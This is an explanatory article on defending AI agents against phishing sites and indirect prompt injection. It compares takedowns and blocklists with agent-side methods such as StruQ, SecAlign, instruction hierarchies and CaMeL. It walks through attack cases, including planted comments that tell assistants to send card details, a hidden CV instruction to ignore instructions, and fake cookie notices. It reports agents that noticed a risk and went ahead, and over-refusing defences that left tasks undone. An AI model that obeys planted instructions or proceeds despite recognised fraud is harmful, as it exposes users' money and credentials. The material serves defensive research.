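# Environment-side hygiene and agent-side robustness as strategies for safe AI agents

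## How web content can deceive an AI agent, and where defences can act

An AI agent is software that carries out multi-step tasks for a user by reading content and using tools. Most agents combine a large language model, a program trained to predict how a text continues, with ordinary software that lets the model open web pages, read email, run code, fill in forms and make payments. People already use agents to shop, book travel and manage accounts. Agents doing this work read a lot of text written by strangers, some of it meant to deceive.

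Defenders have two broad strategies. Environment-side hygiene reduces the hostile content an agent can encounter by having companies refuse suspicious registrations, block known bad addresses and take down hostile pages. Agent-side robustness changes the agent, or the software around it, so that deception succeeds less often or does less harm. How much each strategy can achieve depends on how the deception works and who can interrupt it.

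### Two ways to deceive an agent that pays a bill

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay this month's electricity bill and gives it the account password and a saved card. An email in the inbox looks like it came from the power company and links to a page with the company's logo and a login form. The page's address differs from the real one by a single letter. If the agent uses the page to pay the bill as asked, it gives the password and card number to the criminal who runs the page. This is phishing, which means impersonating a trusted party to obtain credentials, money or data.

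Now suppose the agent reaches the power company's genuine website. Customers can post questions below the billing instructions, and one post contains an instruction for AI assistants to send the customer's card details to a given address before paying. An agent that obeys has fallen for indirect prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in content an agent reads to make it act against its user's wishes. Checking the site's web address would not reveal the attack, because the site really is the company's.

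A fake site can deceive an agent without giving it any command. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models synthetic passwords and personal records, then directed the models to simulated login pages for fictional services. Some pages showed signs of fraud, such as a misspelled address or a certificate warning. When the user supplied the link and asked the agent to sign in, the models leaked information in 19.9% to 76.7% of phishing runs. Every model also leaked information in some runs where the user had asked only for help sorting an inbox. The agents rarely checked a destination unless prompted, and they treated a link from the user or an email as already authorised.

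Agents are also vulnerable to scams that ask for payment. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 363 reported scam websites and tested agents based on six models on them. The agents took the harmful step in 11% to 35% of cases, depending on the model. They proceeded in 28% of scams that asked for a payment, but in only 2% of those that asked for credentials, card details or wallet access. That 2% is lower than the leak rates Ahmed and colleagues found, most likely because every *ScamWorld* site showed a visible warning sign before the final step, while many of Ahmed and colleagues' fake login pages differed from real ones only in the address or the connection.

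Poor recognition explains only part of this. When asked directly whether a site was a scam, the same agents identified 97% of the scam sites. In 45% of the runs where they were deceived, they had mentioned a specific risk and then gone ahead, often citing the user's request as permission. An agent can therefore do harm while doing its assigned task. Refusing also has a drawback, because it leaves legitimate tasks undone, such as paying a real bill. When Ahmed and colleagues tested whether agents would avoid a phishing link and then sign in at the genuine site, the best model did both in 27.7% of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 leaked nothing in that test but never reached the genuine site.

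The planted comment exploits a more basic weakness, which is that a language model has no built-in boundary between instructions and the material it reads. The model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of the web page as one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and predicts the next one. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares this kind of attack with an older one on databases, in which an attacker types a command into a form field meant for data. Programmers can fix that fault because a database engine can keep commands and data apart. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a command in a CV for the screening system to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate.

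Greshake, Endres and colleagues demonstrated such attacks early on, including against Bing's chat service, in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). The paper *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) defines the problem in terms of authority. While an agent carries out a user's legitimate task, an outside source with no right to direct the agent ends up directing it. Attackers have begun to try this for money. *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026), a report by the security company Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, documents live web pages with instructions meant to get an agent to buy a subscription or make a payment.

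In practice, the two deceptions can merge. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective injections now resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through false pretences. One email that outside researchers reported to the company was disguised as a follow-up to a meeting and stated that the reader's assistant had "full authorization" to retrieve employee profiles. The attack worked in half of the tests. The sender of such a message both impersonates a colleague and issues an order. The fake billing site and the planted comment still differ in where they are located, and therefore in who can remove them.

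### Who stands behind a web address

A web address depends on several companies, each of which can intervene at a different point. A registry runs a whole ending such as .com and sets its wholesale terms. A registrar sells individual domain names under that ending to the public. The domain name system directs visitors from the name to a computer but, as the industry publication DNIB points out, holds no content itself. A hosting company stores the pages on its machines and serves them. Platforms such as forums and social networks let users publish under a domain they don't own. Finally, the browser or the agent's own software fetches the page.

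| Party | What it can switch off | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Registry or registrar | A whole domain, with its subdomains and email | The files on the host's machines |
| Host | The pages or the whole site | The name, which its owner can point at another host |
| Platform | A post or an account | The rest of the platform, and copies elsewhere |
| Browser or agent software | Access for its own user | The site, for everyone else |

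Disabling a domain is the highest-level defence and the bluntest. SSAC's *Report on an Interoperable Approach to Addressing Abuse Handling in the DNS* (2021) stresses that a registry or registrar cannot delete a single bad page. Disabling the domain takes down every page and mailbox that relies on it. (SSAC is the security advisory committee of ICANN, which contracts with registries and registrars for generic endings such as .com.) Whether a suspension is sensible therefore depends on who controls the domain.

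ICANN's *Compliance With DNS Abuse Obligations* describes two phishing cases that call for different responses. In the first, a new customer registered a domain five days earlier, and it hosts only a copy of a bank's login screen. This is a maliciously registered domain, meaning one bought for abuse, and the registrar suspends it within two business days. In the second, a phishing page appears on a subdomain of a car-dealership group's domain, which is three years old and carries the group's email. The registrar concludes that this is probably a compromised site, meaning one that someone has broken into, so it leaves the domain running and asks the owner to delete the page by a set date. Both kinds are common. Seven SSAC members, in a dissent to the committee's report, cite research showing that phishers themselves register about half of the domains on which phishing occurs.

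The planted comment fits neither case, because a member of the public typed it into the power company's comment box without buying a domain or breaking in. Only the company, or whoever runs the comment system, can remove it without cutting off every customer. SSAC likewise names the platform as the place to report an abusive account on a major platform. ICANN's contracts help little here. Since April 2024 they have required registrars and registries to act promptly on evidence of five abuses: malware, botnets, phishing, pharming (secretly redirecting visitors to fraudulent sites) and spam that delivers any of these. Instructions aimed at AI agents are not on the list, and hosts have no contract with ICANN.

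### The path from attacker to harm

Between the criminal's plan and the user's loss lie six steps, and a defender can intervene at each of them.

| Step | In the billing example | Defence | Side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | The criminal buys a look-alike name | Registrar or registry refuses or suspends it | Environment |
| Publication | The fake page or the comment goes up | Host, site owner or platform removes it | Environment |
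| Discovery | An email, advert or search result leads the agent there | Mail and search filters; blocklists | Environment, with help from the agent's software |
| Reading | The page's text enters the model's input | Software strips hidden text, flags suspect passages, marks outside content | Agent |
| Deciding | The model enters the password or obeys the comment | Training; warnings; comparison with a trusted address | Agent |
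| Acting | The software sends the data or the money | Limits on tools; confirmation by the user | Agent |

Checks on people who buy domains cannot stop the planted comment, because posting it doesn't require registering a domain. Against the fake site, those checks come early enough to protect every later visitor, human or machine. Discovery matters more than it may seem, because criminals can pay to appear in search results. Wu and colleagues document a fake shop in the name of the supermarket chain Aldi that reached the top of Google's results through a paid advert.

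From the reading step onwards, defence is up to whoever builds or runs the agent. At this step, *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz et al., 2025) treats whatever a tool returns as untrusted, cleans up the raw page, and runs a separate detector over it. Detectors work best on crude injections. OpenAI warns that recognising a well-written one amounts to recognising a lie, often without the necessary context.

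A small amount of help at the deciding step can make an agent much harder to deceive. When Ahmed and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini the official domain and told it to compare the link against it, leakage fell from 71.9% to 22.4%, and the model completed more legitimate logins than before. When the user instead phrased the request warily, the model's leakage fell by about 50 percentage points, but its legitimate completions also fell by about 47. Wu and colleagues found that a one-sentence warning about scams cut deception by 24 points across three models and reduced completion on legitimate sites by only 3.

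Defences at the acting step assume that the model will sometimes be fooled. David C recommends fixed rules outside the model that limit what the system can do, and passes on the principle that a model processing text from some party should have no more privileges than that party. OpenAI describes the same idea in terms of a source, which is a way for an attacker to influence the agent, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous if misused. An attack needs both, so blocking either one stops it. For example, when ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, a check can show the user the data and ask for approval, or block the transfer.

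This works well against the planted comment, because paying a bill never requires sending card details to an address in a forum post. The fake site is harder to defend against because the task itself is to make a payment. A rule that forbids payments would prevent the agent from doing the task, so a useful rule has to name the permitted recipient. Someone must therefore know the power company's real address before the agent starts.

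Research on agent security has focused mainly on the agent's end of this path. In *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web*, Deng, Gui and Zhang (2026) sort defences by where they act in the agent's pipeline, from the wording of prompts to control over tools. They list an ecosystem-wide response among the open challenges.

### Why blocklists straddle the line

A blocklist is a shared list of known hostile addresses that browsers, mail systems and networks block. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry association, accredits organisations to submit reports in bulk to its list and attaches a confidence score to each report. Blocklists are environment-side in that people outside the agent judge the sites, and one entry can protect millions of users. But the site stays up, and an entry has no effect until software on the visitor's side looks it up. If a developer builds an agent that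 fetches pages without checking any list, the agent gets no protection from blocklists, however good they are.

SSAC treats blocking and takedown as the two main remedies and finds different weaknesses in each. Blocking is quick, but blocklists go out of date and include innocent sites. Takedown can end the abuse for everyone, but it may be slow and its results vary by provider. Blocklists can also miss many phishing sites. Wu and colleagues cite a measurement by Kiho Lee and colleagues in which Google Safe Browsing, the blocklist used by several major browsers, flagged fewer than one in five.

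### Phishing as the comparison

Phishing has the longest measured record of removal attempts of any form of online deception. Researchers have timed how long phishing sites survive, and the industry has built reporting channels, shared lists and contract terms to deal with them. SSAC reports significant improvements over more than twenty years of this work, but still calls consistent and timely mitigation "an elusive goal". Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI, which develops AI agents, compared prompt injection attacks on agents to scams and social engineering and judged prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

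The comparison with anti-phishing work may still fail. It fits the fake billing site best, because that site would deceive a person in much the same way, and it fits the planted comment least. That work relies on people noticing a fraud and sending proof, and ICANN gives a screenshot as an example of good evidence. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari and Acharya, 2026) found that about 70% of planted instructions were in parts of a page that browsers do not display, so a screenshot would not show them.

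Intent is also harder to judge than it is with phishing. A copy of a bank's login page on an unrelated domain is rarely innocent, but site owners address AI systems for many reasons, such as protecting their content from copying. Unit 42's own report opens with an instruction for AI agents to treat the article as educational and not to follow the commands it reproduces, and a filter that deleted every instruction to AI systems would delete this one too.

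## The case for cleaning up the environment

Supporters of environment-side hygiene start from the fact that removing a threat protects everyone who might encounter it. Taking down a fake billing page, for example, protects every visitor, whether a person, a well-tested agent or a cheap agent that nobody has updated for a year.

Suppose two assistants keep reaching the same fake page. One gives up its user's password on one visit in five and the other on three in four, roughly the range that Ahmed and colleagues measured across models. If the host deletes the page halfway through the campaign, losses fall by half for both assistants' users. Better training for the weaker assistant would help only its own users, and only once they had the new version. The benefit of removal depends on how quickly the host acts, because deleting the page prevents only later thefts.

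Removing a malicious website also costs the attacker money. For *Taking Down Websites to Prevent Crime*, Hutchings, Clayton and Anderson (2016) interviewed 24 people from takedown companies, impersonated organisations, service providers and UK police, who together had helped remove about 1.3 million websites. Several said that takedowns force criminals to pay again for domains, hosting or access to hacked sites. Defenders can impose that cost without knowing which brand of agent the criminal was targeting. However, the interviewees do takedowns for a living, and nearly all of them used the term "whack-a-mole" for the way sites reappear.

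The last step in the argument is that agent developers cannot fix websites they do not run. In the example of the planted comment, the power company knows which part of its billing page customers can write in, while the agent's developer has to work this out for every site on the web. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) has site owners label the parts of a page that carry strangers' content, which are often few, so that the agent's software can mask them. If an owner supplies no labels, the software infers them. The method assumes an honest owner, so it could help with the planted comment but not with the fake site.

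*AI Agent Traps* (Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, 2026) compares agents on the web to self-driving cars, which must recognise and reject tampered road signs. A road authority would also repair the sign, since the next car might be an older model. According to a summary in Security Boulevard's *The Web Is Full of Traps* (2026), the paper also proposes that websites declare which content they intend for AI, and that reputation systems score domains on their history of hosting malicious material. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) likewise recommends automated reputation models over manually maintained lists of allowed and forbidden sites, partly because of the risk from expired domains, which a new owner can buy.

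Deng and colleagues add that agents increasingly act on one another's summaries, so a malicious page can mislead agents that never visited it. They call for ways to quarantine a compromised service and revoke its access across the whole network.

Most of this infrastructure does not exist yet. One precedent is the set of email standards that let a receiving server verify a sender's domain. According to *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026), these standards significantly reduced some kinds of abuse but did not end spam or phishing, because attackers shifted to other methods.

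### From registration to removal

Defenders already have six measures against a fake site, listed here in the order in which they usually apply.

| Measure | Who acts | On what evidence | What a mistake costs a legitimate owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check before registration | Registry or registrar | Identity documents, ties to the country, risk signals | A delayed or refused name |
| Detection | Takedown company, impersonated brand, host or registry | Scans and complaints | Nothing until someone acts on the report |
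| Blocklisting | List operator, then browsers and mail systems | Reports of a hostile address | Lost visitors, though the site stays up |
| Notice | Takedown company, brand or police write to the host or registrar | The address and proof of the fraud | Time spent responding, or deletion of the site |
| Suspension | Registrar or registry | Signs that the buyer registered the domain for abuse | Loss of the whole website and its email |
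| Tracing related domains | Registrars, registries and investigators | A shared payment card, email address, name or server | Suspicion or suspension by association |

Strict registration checks can work very well against phishing on the domains they cover. *Characterizing and Mitigating Phishing Attacks at ccTLD Scale* (Moura, Daniels et al., 2024) studied 28,754 phishing domains under .nl (Netherlands), .ie (Ireland) and .be (Belgium). Anyone can buy a .nl or .be name, but a .ie buyer needs a connection to Ireland, and the registry manually verifies each registration before completing it. This policy virtually eliminated phishing on newly bought .ie domains. The Belgian registry used a lighter check. Automated rules flagged about 30% of new registrations, and those names did not work until their buyers proved their identity.

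Checks on buyers would not have stopped about 80% of the phishing domains under the three endings, because those domains belonged to compromised sites. Criminals did tend to use newly registered names when impersonating national companies, because a local ending makes the imitation more convincing. Entry checks would therefore help the power company in the billing example more than a global technology brand. However, many Irish companies use .com, so some of the phishing against them probably uses domains outside the Irish registry's control.

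To detect fraud, all three registries receive reports from Netcraft, a security company, and accept complaints from the public. Some hosts look for fraud themselves, and one told Hutchings and colleagues that it removed most phishing sites before anyone asked. Criminals make detection harder by showing a page only to visitors from certain countries, so that the police, the host and the takedown company see nothing wrong. Once someone confirms the fraud, a takedown company can ask browser makers to block the address and search engines to demote it during the slower process of removal.

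A takedown usually begins with a notice that requests action rather than ordering it. Providers can act on the notice because crime generally breaches their terms of service. The sender first has to work out whether to contact the owner or host of a hacked site, or the registrar of a domain bought for fraud. Experienced companies then tailor the request to the recipient. According to Hutchings and colleagues, one provider wants a ticket, another an encrypted list of addresses and a third a phone call in Mandarin. Police carry out relatively few takedowns, and the researchers concluded that they should either get better at them or pay specialists to do them.

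A careful host deletes only the fraudulent pages and tells the owner how the criminals got in. One host also warned other customers with the same weakness. But an interviewee from a takedown company estimated that about one host in five takes down the entire site, so an owner already harmed by the criminals also loses the legitimate pages.

Moura and colleagues recommend acting against both the name and the page when a domain was bought for abuse, since a criminal who keeps one can replace the other. They recommend cleaning up the page first when a site was compromised, as the registrar did in ICANN's car-dealership case. The Belgian registry suspends domains as soon as possible, the Dutch one after 66 hours and the Irish one after 30 days. Waiting gives an innocent owner time to clean up but leaves visitors exposed.

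A domain bought for fraud can be hard to tell from a legitimate one that criminals have compromised. In domain shadowing, for example, criminals steal an owner's registrar password and add their own subdomains. The registrar may then mistake the domain for one bought for fraud and suspend it.

One bad domain can lead investigators to others. A police officer told Hutchings and colleagues about working with a registry to block any registration made with a particular payment card and email address. In another case, investigators tracked a group through the single false identity it used for all its domains. The group then switched to a mix of invented and stolen identities. Stolen identities can point investigators to the wrong person, and one person whose name was on a fraudulent domain received threats from its victims. Registrars often refuse to suspend domains that investigators only expect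 to turn malicious, which protects innocent buyers but makes it harder to act early.

### The suppliers attackers depend on

A criminal can replace a web page in minutes but may need weeks to replace a bank. Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011), in *Click Trajectories*, used such differences to work out where intervention would hurt spammers most. They studied spam for medicines, replica luxury goods and counterfeit software. Between August and October 2010, they gathered nearly a billion web addresses from spam, visited the sites and identified the companies that supplied domain names and hosting. They also placed more than 100 orders to see which banks took the money.

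In one case, an email sent through a network of hijacked computers led to an online pharmacy. A Russian registrar had sold the domain name, a machine in China directed visitors to the site, and a machine in Brazil served the pages. The payment went to a bank in Azerbaijan, and the pills arrived from India ten days later.

The researchers compared these suppliers by how many alternatives the spammers had and how hard it would be to switch. Hosting was a poor target because spammers could choose from thousands of providers and millions of hacked machines. A single registrar had sold almost 40% of the advertised domains, but spammers could easily move to another, and domains could cost less than a dollar each in bulk. Banks were harder to replace. Three of them handled payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods. Opening a new merchant account, which a seller needs to accept cards, took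 days or weeks, and payment processors held back some of the seller's money as security.

The 95% figure is an extrapolation. Levchenko and colleagues had bank details for 76 purchases and assumed that every site selling under the same brand used the same bank, which held in all but two cases. Over another four months of ordering, many sellers changed banks, but only one new bank appeared. The researchers proposed that banks issuing cards to US customers refuse certain payments to listed banks. Investigators could update the list with a few test purchases faster than sellers could open new accounts, an advantage the researchers called "a rare asymmetry favoring the anti-spam community".

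Brand owners later tried a version of this, making test purchases and complaining to the card networks about the accounts they found. Some sellers of counterfeit software shut down, while others moved to new banks. McCoy's *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* describes systems that the sellers' payment processors built to reject test purchases while letting real customers through, partly by sharing blacklists with one another.

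Customers may adapt less readily than sellers. *Undermining Cybercrime* (Pandey, Brunt and McCoy, 2017) analysed the leaked database of VDOS, a service that flooded websites with traffic for a fee. After researchers and police disrupted such services' access to PayPal, VDOS switched to Bitcoin, but customers who had used regulated payment methods were unlikely to do the same.

A fake shop that takes card payments from agents needs a bank, just as the spammers did. The agents in *ScamWorld* were clearly vulnerable to payment scams, so targeting the payment bottleneck addresses an important part of the problem. It doesn't address password theft, which requires no merchant account.

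Sellers of ready-made phishing kits are the closest equivalent in password theft to the spammers' banks. One of them, Tycoon 2FA, was a subscription service that let criminals take over accounts even when users had a second login check. By mid-2025 it accounted for about 62% of the phishing attempts that Microsoft blocked, according to Shadowserver's *Tycoon 2FA Phishing-as-a-Service Disruption*. In March 2026, police forces and companies coordinated by Europol, the EU's police agency, seized 330 of its domains, while Cloudflare removed the service's projects from its hosting platform.

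CrowdStrike's *Tycoon2FA Phishing-as-a-Service Platform Persists Following Takedown* reports that activity fell to 25% of its earlier level for two days after the takedown and then recovered. Many criminals depended on this one supplier, but the operation targeted domains and hosting, which *Click Trajectories* had found easiest to replace, and nobody had reported an arrest. CrowdStrike still defends such operations because they delay criminals and damage the seller's reputation among its customers. Trend Micro, which supplied intelligence for the seizure, argues that coordinated action makes it harder to rebuild unnoticed, at least in the short to medium term. Both companies sell protection against these attacks, and neither supports its claim with a measurement of losses avoided.

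### Wrongful removal and censorship

The main objection to takedown is that it lets private companies switch off websites without a court's involvement. Hutchings and colleagues found no standard procedure or oversight for most requests, so hosts and registrars are the main safeguard, and many of them hardly check the requests they receive. False requests are very easy to send. Some senders make mistakes, such as leaving a hyphen out of a domain name, and companies have asked for the removal of their own marketing sites. Others misuse the process to attack a competitor or silence a whistleblower, and governments can use their control over domain names against dissidents.

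Nobody knows how often mistaken takedowns happen. Two interviewees called them extremely rare, but seven others named them as a real consequence of the work. The people who send requests may never learn of their errors, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that mistakes are rare.

Supporters reply that phishing is easier to judge than most disputed content, and that providers can set different rules for each. EasyDNS, a registrar and hosting company, refused a takedown request from a UK police unit in 2013, asking how the police could call a site criminal before a court had decided. Its policy requires police to bring a court order unless there is an imminent threat to health or safety or to the stability of the internet, and it counts phishing and malware as threats to stability. The best-known wrongful removals that Hutchings and colleagues describe were over copyright, which these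 exceptions don't cover. US authorities took down the music site Dajaz1 and the sports site Rojadirecta, and the owners recovered them only after long legal fights.

This answers much of the censorship objection for a copied bank login page, but less of it for a hacked shop whose host deletes everything. The shop's owner needs a quick way to get the site back. If reputation scores for agents reflect a domain's history of hosting malicious content, the shop could also keep losing customers who use agents long after the owner has cleaned up the site, and the owner would have no notice to contest.

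## The case for making agents robust

Changing the agent avoids most disputes over wrongful removal. When a developer trains an agent to distrust a page, the page stays online for everyone else. If the agent's distrust is mistaken, its user is left with an unfinished task, whereas a mistaken takedown can take a shop owner's whole website offline. Supporters disagree about what to change in the agent. Some want agents that recognise deception and refuse to go along with it, while others assume that some deception will succeed and limit what a deceived agent can do.

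Both camps argue that protection built into an agent goes wherever the agent goes, including private mailboxes, small forums and sites whose hosts ignore complaints. They also argue that the developer can update every copy at once, without persuading thousands of hosts and registrars to cooperate. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, notes that Anthropic recently made a protection called auto mode the default in Claude Code, its coding agent. A default like this covers people who would never look for a security setting. It also gives them all the same weakness, and the security researcher Johann Rehberger has already reported an attack on auto mode. The change doesn't protect people who use other companies' agents.

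### Training models to ignore planted instructions

The planted comment can work because instructions and data are mixed together. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem in early payphones, which sent control signals down the same line as the caller's voice. A toy whistle from a cereal box happened to produce the tone that meant a caller had hung up, and people could use it to make free calls until the phone system moved its control signals to a separate channel.

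StruQ gives language models two channels as well. Ordinary software puts the developer's prompt in one section of the input and the outside data in another, with reserved markers between them. It deletes any copies of those markers from the data, so an attacker cannot fake the start of a new prompt. StruQ then trains the model on examples where the data section contains an extra instruction and the correct answer ignores it. A model prompted to decide whether an email is trying to sell something, for example, should judge the email even when its last line is an order to answer "no". After this training, hand-written attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time, although computer-optimised attacks succeeded far more often.

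*SecAlign* (2024) trains a model on pairs of responses to an input that contains a planted instruction. In each pair, the good response answers the user's request, and the bad one obeys the planted instruction. Let *g* be the factor by which training has changed the probability of the good response, and let *b* be the same factor for the bad response. Training minimises −log σ(β(log *g* − log *b*)), which falls as the good response becomes more likely relative to the bad one. Here σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the model stays to the original model. SecAlign's developers do not consider it sufficient protection on its own.

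Training of this kind can also teach models to ignore legitimate instructions. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) reports that SecAlign put its planted instructions at the end of the data, and that models learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, even when it was the user's own. When a user asked for a change to a rent payment, one such model returned an empty answer.

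The researchers moved about half of the planted instructions to the beginning of the data. They tested the resulting model on AgentDojo, a widely used set of 97 tasks in simulated office, banking, chat and travel software. The share of tasks the model completed rose from 15.5% to 84.5%. Attacks succeeded 1.9% of the time, compared with 14.7% for the original model.

### Ranking instructions by their source

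Most agents take instructions from more than one legitimate party, so developers also need to decide whose instructions prevail. OpenAI's instruction hierarchy ranks four sources, from highest to lowest: system messages from the company that provides the model, the developer, the user, and the results of tools, including web pages. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule exactly. It starts with every response the model could give, then goes through the sources in order of rank, keeping only the responses that satisfy each source's instructions. It skips any source whose instructions would leave no responses.

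Suppose the developer of the bill-paying agent has instructed it to send card details only to the company being paid. The planted comment contains an instruction to send them elsewhere, which conflicts with the developer's higher-ranking instruction and is overridden. The fake billing page creates no conflict, because the agent can follow its payment request while doing what the user asked. Ranking instructions therefore does little to prevent phishing. Taken literally, the ranking rule would even allow a web page to add its own request, as long as no higher-ranking instruction forbids it.

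Guo and colleagues trained a model to follow this ranking by having a second model attack it. The attacker received a high-ranking instruction, such as a rule to answer only in a certain format, and wrote messages intended to make the first model break it. It revised its messages based on which ones worked. A short program graded the first model's answers, because a model grader might be easier to fool.

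A model could score well on many such tests by refusing everything, so some tasks counted refusal as failure. In one, the system message contained a password described as not confidential. After training, GPT-5-mini followed the ranking in an average of 94.1% of cases across 16 tests, up from 84.1%.

Anthropic similarly trains Claude on simulated web content that contains planted instructions, and rewards it for identifying and refusing them, even when they sound urgent or official.

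### Screening what the agent reads

Developers can add a separate detector to an existing agent without retraining anything, and Anthropic scans all the untrusted content that Claude receives.

Web pages are difficult to screen for attacks because they are full of harmless text that resembles commands. Zhang and colleagues built a test set of 14,719 samples and put such text in both the safe and the malicious pages, so that a detector could not succeed by reacting to suspicious words. They found that large reasoning models can detect attacks well but add delays that users would notice. Many commercial models also don't provide a score that operators could use to trade off missed attacks against false alarms.

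Useful pages contain real instructions, too. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) has 60 shopping, coding and everyday tasks in which the agent has to follow at least one helpful instruction from outside, such as a checkout page's request to log in first. A detector from ProtectAI mistook these instructions for attacks, and agents using it completed almost none of the tasks. Meta's PromptGuard 2 let the helpful instructions through, but when it found an attack, it discarded the whole page or email, including information the agent needed for the task. With GPT-4o as the agent, task completion under attack fell from 56% to 21%.

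Continuing to use the rest of the page has its own risk. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) concludes that in many settings an agent that finds a malicious instruction in a document probably should not keep using the rest of the document. In the case of the planted comment, following that advice would make the agent leave the power company's genuine website because of a stranger's post.

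The best argument for making agents robust is that an agent can recognize deception where no fixed rule separates the right action from the wrong one. A fake shop, for example, asks for the same things in the same order as a real one. The *ScamWorld* results suggest that agents already have much of this ability, and that the remaining problem is getting them to use it. Models are also getting better at resisting planted instructions. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on Anthropic's Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. OpenAI expects a sufficiently intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a person, though not always at an acceptable cost.

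A model that resists planted instructions may still miss a fake invoice. Small failure rates also matter, and Anthropic called the 1% attack success rate in an earlier result a meaningful risk. At that rate, an attacker who reached 10,000 agents would deceive about 100 of them.

### Keeping the planner away from the page

The second camp plans for those 100 agents. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. The worker's employer expects some customers to lie, so its software caps how much the worker can refund. The cap limits the loss however convincing the lie is. People can also check the cap by reading the code, but they can't check a habit a model learned in training that way.

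Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind extended this principle to an agent's whole task in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Their system, CaMeL, builds on a 2023 proposal by Willison to use two models, so that the one choosing the actions never reads strangers' text. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how the parts fit together:

- The planner is a model that sees the user's request and a description of the available tools. It writes the complete plan as a short computer program.
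- The reader is a model that handles emails, web pages and other outside content. It has no tools and can only supply values that the plan calls for, such as a date or an address.
- The interpreter is ordinary software. It runs the program, operates the tools and stores the reader's answers without showing them to the planner.

A planted instruction can make the reader supply a false value, but it cannot add a step to the plan. The interpreter tags each value with its origin and the parties who may see it, to limit the harm from false values. Anything computed from an untrusted value also counts as untrusted.

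*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sends a message to an address it found in an email. The address is tagged as untrusted because the reader took it from the email, while the subject and body have no such tag, since the planner wrote them before the email was opened. Before each tool call, a short function called a policy checks the tags and allows or refuses the action. Here the policy requires a trusted subject and body, so the message goes out with the right contents even if the email contains an attack.

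This guarantee can fail when one agent passes work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents, each with its own CaMeL protection: a coordinator, a database reader and a messaging agent. They asked the coordinator to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The coordinator pasted text from the database into its request to the messaging agent, whose planner treated the whole request as coming from a trusted user. An instruction planted in the database then made the messaging agent also send the applicants' details to an outsider.

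The researchers fixed this by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter blocks any instruction that contains text from a tool. In tests on five models, planted instructions succeeded an average of 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the two channels.

### Paying the electricity bill with CaMeL

Suppose the user who wants to pay this month's electricity bill has an agent built on CaMeL and has already saved the power company's web address and payment account. The planner reads only the user's request and the tool descriptions. It writes a three-step plan: open the saved address, have the reader find the amount due, and pay that amount into the saved account.

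At the second step, the reader processes the planted comment, which tells AI assistants to send the card details elsewhere before paying. Even if the comment manipulates the reader, the reader has no tool for sending anything, and the interpreter accepts only a number from it. No step in the plan sends card details to a stranger, so the theft fails.

The comment could still make the reader report the wrong amount, such as £900 instead of £90. Xiang and colleagues found this gap in a CaMeL payment policy, which restricts who can receive money but not how much. The attacker would gain nothing here, since the extra £810 would go to the power company, but the user would have to get it back. A limit close to the user's normal bill would prevent the overpayment.

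Now suppose the user has saved no details and the bill comes by email. The planner writes a different plan: find the latest bill, have the reader extract the recipient and the amount, and pay. A fake invoice fits this plan. It contains no instructions for AI systems, the steps run in the intended order, and the reader correctly extracts the recipient and the amount. Whether the criminal who sent it gets the money depends on the policy for choosing a recipient.

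| Policy for the recipient | Fake invoice | Genuine invoice |
|---|---|---|
| The user must name it in the request | Fails | Fails as well |
| It may come from an email | Goes through | Goes through |
| It must match an account the user has saved | Fails | Goes through if the user has saved the company's account |
| The user must approve any recipient found in an email | Goes through if the user misses the fraud | Goes through after an interruption |

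The first policy resembles the one Xiang and colleagues describe for CaMeL's payment tool. They give paying an emailed bill as an example of a legitimate task that such a policy blocks. Matching saved accounts works best for companies the user already pays. A new supplier has no saved account to match, so the agent's safety again depends on whether the information in its environment is genuine.

Agents that operate a screen give attackers more opportunities. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that click and type like a person. Because the planner cannot see the screen, it writes instructions in advance for things that might appear, such as a cookie notice the agent has to dismiss. The researchers hid a fake cookie notice in an advert. The agent followed its plan, clicked on the notice and landed on the attacker's site.

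Tags do little to prevent this. A policy can identify a tool that sends money, but a click at a certain point on the screen might dismiss a notice or delete a file. Foerster and colleagues tried two defences, comparing the screenshot with the page's code and asking a second model to check each click, and built attacks that defeat both. They concluded that any protection against such false cues will be probabilistic, so the second camp faces the same recognition problem as the first.

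### Limiting permissions and isolating outside content

Restricting an agent's permissions is simpler than rebuilding it around a planner and a reader. Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the tools and data that its task requires. An agent paying a bill can read the relevant emails, open one website and make one payment. It cannot delete files or email strangers, so an attack that depends on either will fail.

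The right permissions are hard to know in advance. Xiang and colleagues discuss an AgentDojo task in which the user asks the agent to add a new employee to a company's chat channels, and the details are in another employee's message. The agent should have permission to add that one person to those channels, but nobody can specify this until the agent has read the message.

Li and colleagues saw the same problem in two defences. Tool Filter selects tools at the start of a task and often left out ones the agent needed later. Progent adjusts permissions as the agent works, but its errors accumulated over long tasks until it blocked almost every useful tool.

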